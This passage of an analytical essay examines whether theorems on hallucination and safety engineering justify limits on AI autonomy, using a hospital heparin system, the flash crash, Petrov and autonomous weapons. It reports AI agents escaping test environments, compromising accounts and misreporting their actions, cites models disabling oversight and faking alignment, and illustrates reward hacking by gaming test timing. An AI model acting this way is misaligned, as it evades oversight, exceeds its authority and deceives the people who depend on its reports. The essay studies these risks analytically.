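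where miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The small terms stay small if false statements vastly outnumber true ones and no unseen statement is much likelier than the rest. *Innovation (2026)* notes that under a weaker version of these assumptions the bound becomes empty once the training text is large enough.

Calibration is the assumption that matters most. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not show that hallucination is inevitable, because developers train models further after they have learned from text, and this training reduces both hallucination and calibration. They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or facts that appear many times in the training text. If heparin doses follow a rule based on weight and blood results, the bound does not apply to them. It could apply to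 a dangerous interaction with a rare drug described in only one published case report, if the model has to recall it from memory.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to errors in general. They compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model can be used for sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors.

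If the sorter accepts a share *a* of the false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|*E*|, so their total probability is more than *a*. If the sorter rejects a share *b* of true text, a calibrated model also gives the rejected statements a total probability of about *b*. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this can belong to true statements, and the rest goes to false ones. The model's error rate is therefore at least about *a* + *b* − |*V*|/|*E*|. On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, the sorter's error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, so the model's error rate is at least about twice the sorter's.

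Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned from text but have had no further training. They describe a simple system that could never hallucinate. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why further training has not fixed the problem. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Since a wrong answer also scores zero, a model does best by always guessing, and developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is nine points if *t* is 0.9. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average from answering only if *p* is greater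 than *t*. People can change how tests are scored, so hallucinations that result from the scoring are not inherent in language models.

Better scoring may still leave some errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that if a model has too little memory to store all the arbitrary facts it learned, the best use of that memory involves giving high confidence to some falsehoods. This holds even with perfect data and training. A hospital could keep such facts in a database instead of relying on the model's memory.

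### A limit on computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, start from how much calculation a language model does. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. They estimate that an input of *N* tokens takes on the order of *N*²·*d* operations, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. One small model performed the same number of operations, 109,243,372,873, on any 17-token input, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

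Their theorem is that a model will unavoidably hallucinate if its instructions contain a task that takes more computation than this. They count a lucky right answer as a hallucination too. The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, which established that computers can solve some problems only when given more time. Sikka and Sikka add that one agent cannot in general check another's work on such tasks. Their example is a claim to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. A checker that compares every possible route has about 6 × 10¹⁶ to consider.

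But a shortcut that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 420 million operations, far fewer than the small model performed on 17 tokens. A language model might not be able to carry out that method internally, but it could call a program that does. The theorem is correct for tasks that need a minimum amount of computation whatever the method, because a model limited to a smaller fixed amount can't do them.

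The most important assumption is that the amount of computation is fixed. A model does a new round of calculation for every token, so it can do more by writing out more steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this solves the problem for models that reason at length before answering, because each step is still limited and the number of steps is too small for many tasks. They call this an intuition and have not proved it. Many limited steps can still add up to a long calculation. The number of steps is a real constraint, but developers can raise it, though this takes more computation. Calculating a heparin dose should need far less computation than either limit allows.

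### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* proves that no system can have all three qualities in its title. Under the paper's strict definitions, a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

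Their main example is deciding whether a program always stops. What they call the Gödel program takes as input another program *P* and a record of the system examining *P*. If the record is genuine and concludes that *P* always stops, the Gödel program runs *P* on that same input and outputs something different from *P*'s output. Otherwise it stops at once.

If the system is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it runs *P* only when the system has correctly found that *P* always stops. But the system can never find that the Gödel program always stops. If it did, someone could give the Gödel program a copy of itself and the record of that finding. The program would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. An accurate system therefore can't determine whether the Gödel program always stops, although anyone who trusts the system can prove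 in a few lines that it does.

The result depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning, since failing one specially built puzzle is enough to disqualify a system. Developers could train a new version to solve that puzzle, but the new version would fail another. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and to systems that only need to be roughly right about probabilities. They acknowledge that such systems could still solve a vast number of other problems.

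The theorem is of little help to the nurse, because the system it describes makes no errors. The system's only fault is that it says "don't know", or fails to answer, where a person could have worked out the answer. A heparin system that did this and called a doctor would be safer than most.

### Rice's theorem and the verification of AI

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever orders a tenfold overdose, as opposed to properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

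*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the question of whether an AI always behaves as people intend. Suppose the hospital had a verifier that could correctly label any dosing program safe or unsafe. A malicious programmer could write a dosing program that runs the verifier on its own code, then gives an overdose if the verifier labels it safe and doses correctly if the verifier labels it unsafe. The verifier is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

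*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic (2026)* concludes from Rice's theorem that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain". It also concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system may be safe even if this can't be proved within a given formal framework. These claims hold for a verifier that must handle every possible program, but the hospital needs to verify only one program and can choose one that is easy to verify.

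Melo and colleagues stress this themselves, and recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards. A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. But a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values, which is far too many to check one by one.

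A more practical option is a filter that sits between the system and the pump and replaces any rate above a set limit with a safe one. As with a physical limit on the pump, the hospital can rule out such rates without verifying the system. It only has to verify the filter, which may be a few lines of code. A filter can't guarantee the right dose for each patient, because nobody can write a rule that recognises the right dose in every case. Melo and colleagues likewise say that the main difficulty is defining what the filter should allow.

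### Likely inputs and the option to abstain

Xu and colleagues argue that errors can't be negligible because each model has infinitely many of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that they can be. Suppose one input accounts for half of all uses of a model, the next most common for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on without end. A model that is right about the 30 most common inputs and wrong about all the rest makes infinitely many errors, but people encounter one only about once in a billion uses.

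This reply works against proofs about all possible inputs, including those about the Gödel program and the self-examining dosing program. It is weaker in war, where an enemy can choose the inputs. It does not work against Kalai and Vempala's bound, which concerns how often a model errs in ordinary output. Avoiding that bound requires keeping the model from guessing.

A system that may abstain can avoid all errors, if only by never answering. Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that a system that never errs must abstain on some questions that have definite answers. This is because no program can answer "yes" to every statement of arithmetic that a standard set of axioms can prove and "no" to every statement those axioms can disprove. Imamura notes that this obstacle is absent from some simpler branches of mathematics, and that the theorem, a worst-case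 result, does not estimate how often real systems err.

Abstaining also has a practical drawback, because a system that is bad at telling which of its answers are wrong will withhold right ones too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust (2026)* uses simulated data to estimate this loss for a model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. A heparin system like this would withhold about 39 right doses in every hundred cases and leave those cases to a doctor. That might be acceptable on a well-staffed ward, but not for an implanted defibrillator, where nobody can take over. Developers can reduce the loss by making the model better at judging its own answers.

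### Reasoning, tools and checkers

Each proof covers a certain kind of system, and developers can add features that the proof leaves out. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. Longer reasoning removed that error, but it would not let a model recall a fact it had never learned.

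Outside tools make a larger difference. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or a reasoning program, because examples are then not its only source of information about the ground truth. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, claiming to prove that a model that looks things up escapes the limit completely. But they treat the source as an oracle, which in computing theory means something that always answers correctly. A hospital's records contain mistakes, and a search may find nothing relevant. Kalai and colleagues add that a model has the same incentive to guess after a failed search as before.

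Whether a checker helps depends on the task. Finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed answer by adding. Checking a claim that no such numbers exist may be as hard as searching for them. Similarly, a program that catches tenfold heparin errors might miss a slightly wrong rate for an unusual patient. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the checker rejects an answer.

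### Whether the proofs apply to people

The diagonal argument applies to any procedure that a computer could in principle carry out, not only to language models. If a nurse's decisions follow such a procedure, the nurse can have a row in the table, and some of the nurse's decisions will be wrong under some ground truth. People also have limited memory and time to calculate. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, though they think people learn to admit doubt from experience outside school.

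Panigrahy and Sharan describe an argument, associated with John Lucas and Roger Penrose, that humans are exempt from such limits because they can see the truth of statements that no machine can prove. A common objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan don't rely on the argument, and say that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. Their theorem gives people an advantage only on puzzles about a particular system they trust.

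Inevitable error would therefore disqualify the night staff as well as the software, though one may still be safer than the other.

### From "errors are inevitable" to "autonomy is unsafe"

The next table shows how far each result supports the claim that a system can never be free of errors.

| Result | Does it rule out a system without errors? | Does it give an error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, if the system must answer every computable question and learns only from examples | No |
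| Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues | Yes, for calibrated models that state arbitrary facts | Yes, a minimum for those facts |
| Sikka and Sikka | Yes, if the system must complete a task that needs more computation than it can do | No |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | No; an accurate system can exist but must leave some problems unsolved | No |
| Rice's theorem | No; it limits programs that check other programs | No |

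Xu and colleagues go on to a conclusion about autonomy. They write that without external aids, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making", and call this a direct corollary of their result. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models (2025)* similarly takes the proof to reinforce the need for external aids and human intervention. The argument from error to autonomy has this form:

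1. A system of this kind will make errors.
2. A system that will make errors should not act alone in a critical domain.
3. Therefore, a system of this kind should not act alone in a critical domain.

The theorems support only the first premise. Xu and colleagues nearly state the second when they say that errors in decisions about human life are very likely to be unacceptable, but that is a judgement about risk, not a result of the mathematics. Taken literally, the second premise would rule out defibrillators, which sometimes give unnecessary shocks, and the software that flies airliners. Xu and colleagues' conclusion does not require a person to approve each decision either, since the aids they list include databases and programmed safeguards as well as human control.

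A more plausible second premise is that a system should not act alone if its errors are too frequent or too severe. The first premise would then have to show that its errors are that frequent or severe. Only the statistical bounds give a frequency, and they apply to models recalling arbitrary facts. Few hospitals would use those models without further training. None of the theorems addresses how severe the errors are. For example, a system that sets heparin infusion rates might be certain to make errors, yet never make one worse than setting a rate five per cent too high.

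If any chance of error is too high in some domains, and nuclear command is the obvious candidate, then full AI autonomy is ruled out there even without the theorems, because hardware can fail even if the software is perfect. The same standard would also rule out human officers, who make mistakes too. Anyone who wants to exclude only machines has to explain why a mistaken launch by a machine is less acceptable than one by a person, or show that it is more likely.

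The theorems matter to anyone who sets a standard for such systems. A hospital waiting for a general-purpose model that can answer anything and never hallucinates will never get one. Better models may never satisfy a doctor who demands that no dose ever be wrong, but none of these proofs shows that a heparin system can't keep tenfold overdoses to one in a million doses, if the doctor would accept that rate.

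## How a reliable system can still be unsafe

A heparin system that meets the doctor's standard of at most one tenfold overdose in a million doses could still kill a patient while working as designed. The laboratory's computer might send a zero while a blood sample is waiting for analysis. The dosing software would process the zero as a clotting time, which would indicate that the patient's blood was clotting too fast, so it would raise the heparin rate by a permitted amount. An hour later it might do the same again. The patient could bleed even though both programs were working as specified and no tenfold overdose had occurred.

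In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other. Her main example is the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, which she calls a component interaction accident. The lander's legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals, but the people who wrote the landing software had been told that such signals meant the craft was on the ground, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, and making either more reliable would not have saved the lander.

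Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. Safety also depends on the surroundings. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall, where it is just as reliable but more dangerous.

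Leveson writes in the column that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents, and that none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is less striking than it sounds, because after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. She makes a stronger practical point that testing can show that software matches its requirements, but not that the requirements are safe. The problem is worse with a trained AI model, because nobody writes requirements for most of what it does. The nearest equivalent is often the score that developers trained it to raise.

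### The argument that risk comes from autonomy

The nurse might now argue that letting the system act alone is dangerous, however reliable it is. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. They drew a list of 14 values, such as privacy and safety, from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and research on AI agents. They then judged how each value fares as people give up control. They sort the risks into three kinds, and a value can appear under more than one.

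| Kind of risk | Meaning | Values affected |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The underlying model causes the risk at every level of autonomy | Accuracy, consistency, equity, humanlikeness, sustainability, trust, truthfulness |
| Amplified | More autonomy makes an existing weakness worse | Accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust, truthfulness |
| Countervailing | More autonomy brings both risks and benefits | Assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance, sustainability |

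Autonomy can also amplify an inherent risk such as inaccuracy. If the heparin system only prints a summary of blood results, a nurse may notice a false figure, but if it also orders tests and changes the rate, the error can affect several decisions before anyone sees it. Mitchell and colleagues add that steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm, and that an agent may find ways of working outside the fixed scope of the guardrails people set.

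These are good reasons to expect new kinds of failure, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure any of the risks. They also treat safety unevenly, listing it only among the amplified risks even though they say robots could spare people from defusing bombs or working in hazardous factories. If robots can do more of this work when they need less guidance, autonomy has both risks and benefits for safety too.

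"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" finds no clear benefit in agents that write and run their own code without preset limits, and favors agents over which people keep some control. It mentions opponents who think fully autonomous agents could make up for human error and irrationality. It replies that humans should always keep some control, which repeats its position without explaining why human error matters less.

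### The case for a permanent prohibition

Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments for permanent human oversight of AI, and these vary widely in strength. One is that people will lose their jobs to AI, which may be a reason to keep human overseers but does not show that a system is unsafe without them. Another relies on the OECD's count of AI incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to more than 600 from February 2023. But ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it. The count also isn't limited to fully autonomous systems, which Adewumi and colleagues define as systems that set their own objectives.

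Their strongest argument combines what they say about existential threat with what they say about AI escaping control:

1. A system that can set its own objectives may adopt one that is disastrous for people.
2. Such a system may resist attempts to correct or stop it.
3. If nobody oversees it, nobody may stop it before the harm is irreversible.
4. Therefore, people must always oversee such a system.

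For the first two premises, they cite 2024 experiments in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The argument does not depend on a high probability, since even a small chance of human extinction would be a serious reason for caution.

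The conclusion is harder to defend, because other evidence in the same paper suggests that oversight may fail. Adewumi and colleagues describe models that pretend to share their developers' aims, models that leave things out when they explain their reasoning, and users who accept AI output without question. An overseer might therefore approve the action that oversight was supposed to prevent. The argument shows that people need some way to stop such a system, but not that having a person supervise it would be enough. They leave the form of oversight to developers and others in each field.

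Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that developers can simply make AI friendly. They reply that developers already try, and that training a model on human approval can teach it to flatter people or exploit the scoring. They also cite a finding that training a model to be helpful partly conflicts with training it to be harmless. This is good evidence that the problem isn't easy, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever solve it. Another counterargument is that we can rely on companies' safety testing. They reply that such testing doesn't guarantee safety. But human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either, so the lack of a guarantee can't be the reason to accept one safeguard and reject the other.

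Other critics argue that a rational machine would never change its final goal, because the change would defeat that goal. Adewumi and colleagues answer that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a mark of intelligence. Even if the critics are right, a machine that never changes its goal is dangerous when people have given it the wrong one.

### Wrong goals pursued competently

In machine learning, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose the hospital trains the heparin system to maximise the share of blood tests that fall within the target range. If the system only sets the rate, it can improve its score only by dosing better, but if it also decides when to test, it could learn to test at the hours when results are most likely to be in range. The share of results in range might then rise from 80 to 95 per cent, while the share of time that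 patients spend in range falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

A less capable system might never find this trick, so greater capability makes the harm worse. Making the system better at its task, the usual remedy for unreliability, would therefore not help. A more capable system may also understand better what the hospital wanted, but it will act on that understanding only if its training has given it a reason to, and this training rewarded test results.

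The heparin system is pursuing the goal that the hospital gave it, not one of its own. The hospital's mistake was to measure the wrong thing. The system can therefore have this problem even though it falls far short of what Adewumi and colleagues call full autonomy.

### AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also fell short in telling users what work it had done. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

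The model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The heparin system would face a similar choice if a missing blood result kept it from finishing a treatment.

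OpenAI's agents had already caused incidents that year. During a cybersecurity evaluation, some escaped the test environment, compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues worked. Digital Trends reports that the agents were trying to complete their assignment. In a separate case, an agent got past network restrictions at OpenAI, and OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems. Rai adds that an experimental model accessed an Australian health system database.

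These incidents confirm that capable agents can exceed the limits set for them outside simulations. They do not show how often this happens, because the press accounts give no rates and most of the systems were experimental. The agents at Hugging Face were working on a task people had given them, so the case is weak evidence that AI systems adopt objectives of their own.

Leveson distinguishes requirements, which state what a system is for, from constraints, which state the acceptable ways of doing it. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently finished tasks more reliably than its predecessor, but it kept within its authorised scope less reliably, so whether it was less reliable overall depends on what one counts. A hospital that recorded only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. OpenAI tested both and withheld the model. It plans to find out what caused the decline, so it evidently thinks it can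 correct the fault.

### Speed and scale

Automated systems can also do harm because they act faster than people can respond. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report. Markets were already falling when a mutual fund company decided to sell about $4.1 billion of futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, in the form of 75,000 E-Mini contracts.

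The company set a program to target sales of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, its target for the next was 900. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon resold them. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

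| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls a further 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
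| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |

This sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using several programs that took account of price and time and some manual trading.

The selling program did what its users had chosen, and the other traders' computers don't seem to have malfunctioned either, so a test of any one program on its own would probably have missed the danger. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares individual transactions from that day with those from the previous three and finds that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

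The flash crash is nevertheless a poor argument for having a person approve every action. Software ended the fall in E-Mini prices by pausing the market, and no human trader could have kept up while more than 27,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds. People were more involved in the second stage of the crisis, which affected individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the risks. Some firms then withdrew from trading, and others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, which a hospital can't do with an overdose.

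Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 began with an actual fault, according to *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (SEC (2013)). The firm had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old, defective function that could not tell when it had filled an order. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A clerk making the same mistake by hand could have placed only a few orders before someone noticed.

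*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) discusses a general conclusion that the sociologist Charles Perrow drew from accidents of this sort. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and affect one another so quickly that trouble spreads before operators understand it. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. This would be an in-principle objection to some autonomous systems, since no record of good performance would answer it.

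Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only safety measure he considered was adding backup parts, which make a system more complicated. Designers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. The five-second pause in 2010 similarly interrupted the programs' effects on one another. Perrow's objection is therefore strongest where designers can't introduce such gaps, or where even one accident would be too many.

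### The person who doubts an alarm

Automating a decision can also remove someone who would have refused to follow the procedure. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of the Soviet nuclear early-warning system when it reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the common view that he prevented a mistaken retaliatory strike.

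NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says Petrov reported the alarm as false despite protocol and the pressure to act quickly. According to Physics Today, he did so because he thought a real American attack would involve a barrage of missiles, he distrusted the satellites that had raised the alarm, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. In Leveson's terms, an operator who departs from the procedure is unreliable, but may be safe if the procedure is wrong for the situation. A machine that followed the protocol perfectly would have been more reliable than Petrov but also more dangerous.

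Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Petrov prevented a war by himself. Petrov was several levels below the people who could order a launch, and Podvig thinks none of them would have acted on the alarm. If he is right, Petrov's decision was less important, but an automatic system looks no safer, because a fully automatic chain of command would have removed all the people who could have doubted the alarm.

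Probability can be a reason to doubt an alarm. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand, an alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be false than real. Programmers could build this calculation and Petrov's other reasons into a machine, but they would have to think of those reasons in advance, and some would fail in other cases. For example, a rule that dismissed only small attacks would not have dismissed the false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles.

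Mitchell and colleagues cite the 1980 alarm as a warning against ceding control, because people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. But a program could also make that comparison, so the case is better evidence for independent checks than for human ones. The best reason to keep a person involved is that they may notice something nobody thought to include in the program. Doubting an alarm is also risky, since an officer who dismissed a real attack would have left the country unprepared.

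### Harm from human error and delay

If "more autonomy, more risk" refers to total harm, it leaves out the harm people cause when they stay in control. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner. Dulac and colleagues mention the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Passengers died in both cases, and military personnel took part in both decisions to fire.

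Waiting for human approval can also kill patients. Suppose a nurse must approve every change that the heparin system proposes. The nurse catches many mistakes, so the system's errors cause only two deaths a year, but ten more patients die of clots while waiting for approval. Without the nurse, the system's errors cause five deaths a year, but no one dies waiting. Removing the nurse more than doubles the deaths caused by the system, as Mitchell and colleagues might predict, but reduces total deaths from twelve to five.

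With other figures, keeping the nurse would save lives. Autonomy is easiest to justify when waiting does more harm than a wrong action, as with an implanted defibrillator. With a nuclear launch, a wrong action does more harm than waiting, because it could kill millions and nobody could reverse it. For most uses someone has to estimate both kinds of harm, and the rule that risk rises with autonomy covers only the harm from wrong actions.

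### Whether alignment would remove the objection

An objection based on wrong goals is contingent if people can align a system with their intentions and verify the result. Adewumi and colleagues say that seven of their twelve arguments concern misaligned values, and they call for research on detecting and correcting such values. If that research succeeded, most of their reasons for an indefinite prohibition would no longer apply. Some of the other arguments might remain. An attacker could still plant false examples in a system's training data, for instance, although developers may find better defences against that too.

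Verifying that a model is aligned may be harder than aligning it. A model that behaves well only during testing can have the same test record as one that always behaves well. A reliable way to inspect a model's goals directly might remove this objection to full autonomy, but better test scores would not.

Alignment would also leave some dangers in place. In 2010 each trading program may have done what its owner wanted, and the market still collapsed. A launch system with the goals its owners intended would still have received the false report of five missiles in 1983, and its designers would have needed to give it some reason to doubt the report.

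## Decisions that some hold should never be delegated

A hypothetical weapon with none of these faults would pursue the goals its army intended, discount a false report when it should, distinguish a surrender from an ambush, and make fewer mistakes of every kind than the best soldier. The army would send it to find and kill enemy fighters without anyone approving the individual attacks. Anyone who opposed autonomous weapons only because of their errors would have to accept this one. The nurse who would not let the heparin system run a pump, however rarely it erred, might still object to the weapon, but would have to explain why.

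In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that earlier objections to autonomous weapons tend to be contingent, because better technology would remove them. They also complain that these objections usually count against driverless cars, which many people welcome. They offer two objections meant to hold for every future AI and to single out weapons: nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, and machines can't act for the right reasons.

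### Whether moral judgement follows rules

The argument about rules has two steps, and it needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about weapons:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever or whatever decides whom to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
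5. Therefore, a machine should not decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule that permits attacks on tanks fails when an old tank stands in a playground for children to climb on, a case from Robert Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016). Programmers could add an exception for playgrounds, but if McDowell is right, they would never finish adding exceptions.

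The argument is weak because "rules" is ambiguous. If it means rules that a person could write down, a machine may not need them, since modern systems learn from examples and nobody writes rules for most of what they do. If any calculation counts as following rules, a trained network does follow them, but McDowell's argument concerns only codes that people could state and apply, so it does not show that no calculation could match human judgement.

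The philosopher Erich Riesen objects on different grounds in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA. He thinks a weapon does not need its own moral judgement, because people can decide in advance what counts as surrender or how many civilian deaths would be too many, and then test whether the machine applies those decisions reliably.

Purves and colleagues accept that a machine without moral judgement might still do better than soldiers overall. They distinguish empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, practical mistakes, such as firing a moment too late, and moral mistakes, such as giving civilian lives too little weight when all the facts are known. For example, a soldier might make 50 empirical, 30 practical and 10 moral mistakes in 1,000 decisions, while a machine makes 10, 5 and 30. The machine would make three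 times as many moral mistakes but half as many mistakes in all.

The argument about rules therefore depends on performance more than it seems to. If the argument is sound, the weapon in the thought experiment can't exist, because it would eventually meet a case its training had not prepared it for. A machine that kept reaching the same verdicts as experienced soldiers and lawyers in unfamiliar cases would be evidence against the argument. The argument's defenders could still object that the machine was only imitating judgement, but that objection would no longer be about its mistakes.

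### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other argument applies even to a perfect imitation:

1. Whoever or whatever decides whom to kill in war should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines don't have.
3. Therefore, a machine should not decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues' main example is a sociopath who joins the army of a country that is defending itself. He gets no pleasure from killing, but the suffering of others gives him no reason to hold back. He likes following orders, obeys the laws of war and fights very effectively. Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to send such a man into battle, and wrong to send a machine for the same reason.

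The example is persuasive partly because it is hard to believe that this man would keep obeying the rules when nobody was watching. But readers are meant to set aside worries about what he might do. Some will still feel uneasy once they have, and others may not.

Two of the same philosophers later raised a further difficulty. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, 2020) points out that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill out of hatred or other evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

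Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, doubts that soldiers need the right intentions. Just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight, traditionally requires right intentions of leaders who take a country to war. Dombrovszki suggests that in battle it may be enough for commanders to give their orders for the right reasons. He adds that armies want machines to resemble the sociopath because they want precise obedience. An army's wish for obedience doesn't show that the resemblance is harmless.

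Purves and colleagues think there is a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough moral benefit could outweigh. They discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. It would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, so their objection applies to it but not to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. But ordinary mines kill soldiers and civilians alike, so the autonomous mine might still be the better weapon. Their objection is in-principle because better performance never removes it, but performance can still affect whether the benefits outweigh it.

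### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom to put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. His argument is roughly this:

1. People may wage war only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. They can't justly hold the designers responsible, because the designers built the weapon to learn and adapt, and so can't predict or control what it does.
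3. They can't justly hold the commander responsible, because the commander can't control its choices either.
4. They can't hold the machine responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so people may not wage war with such weapons.

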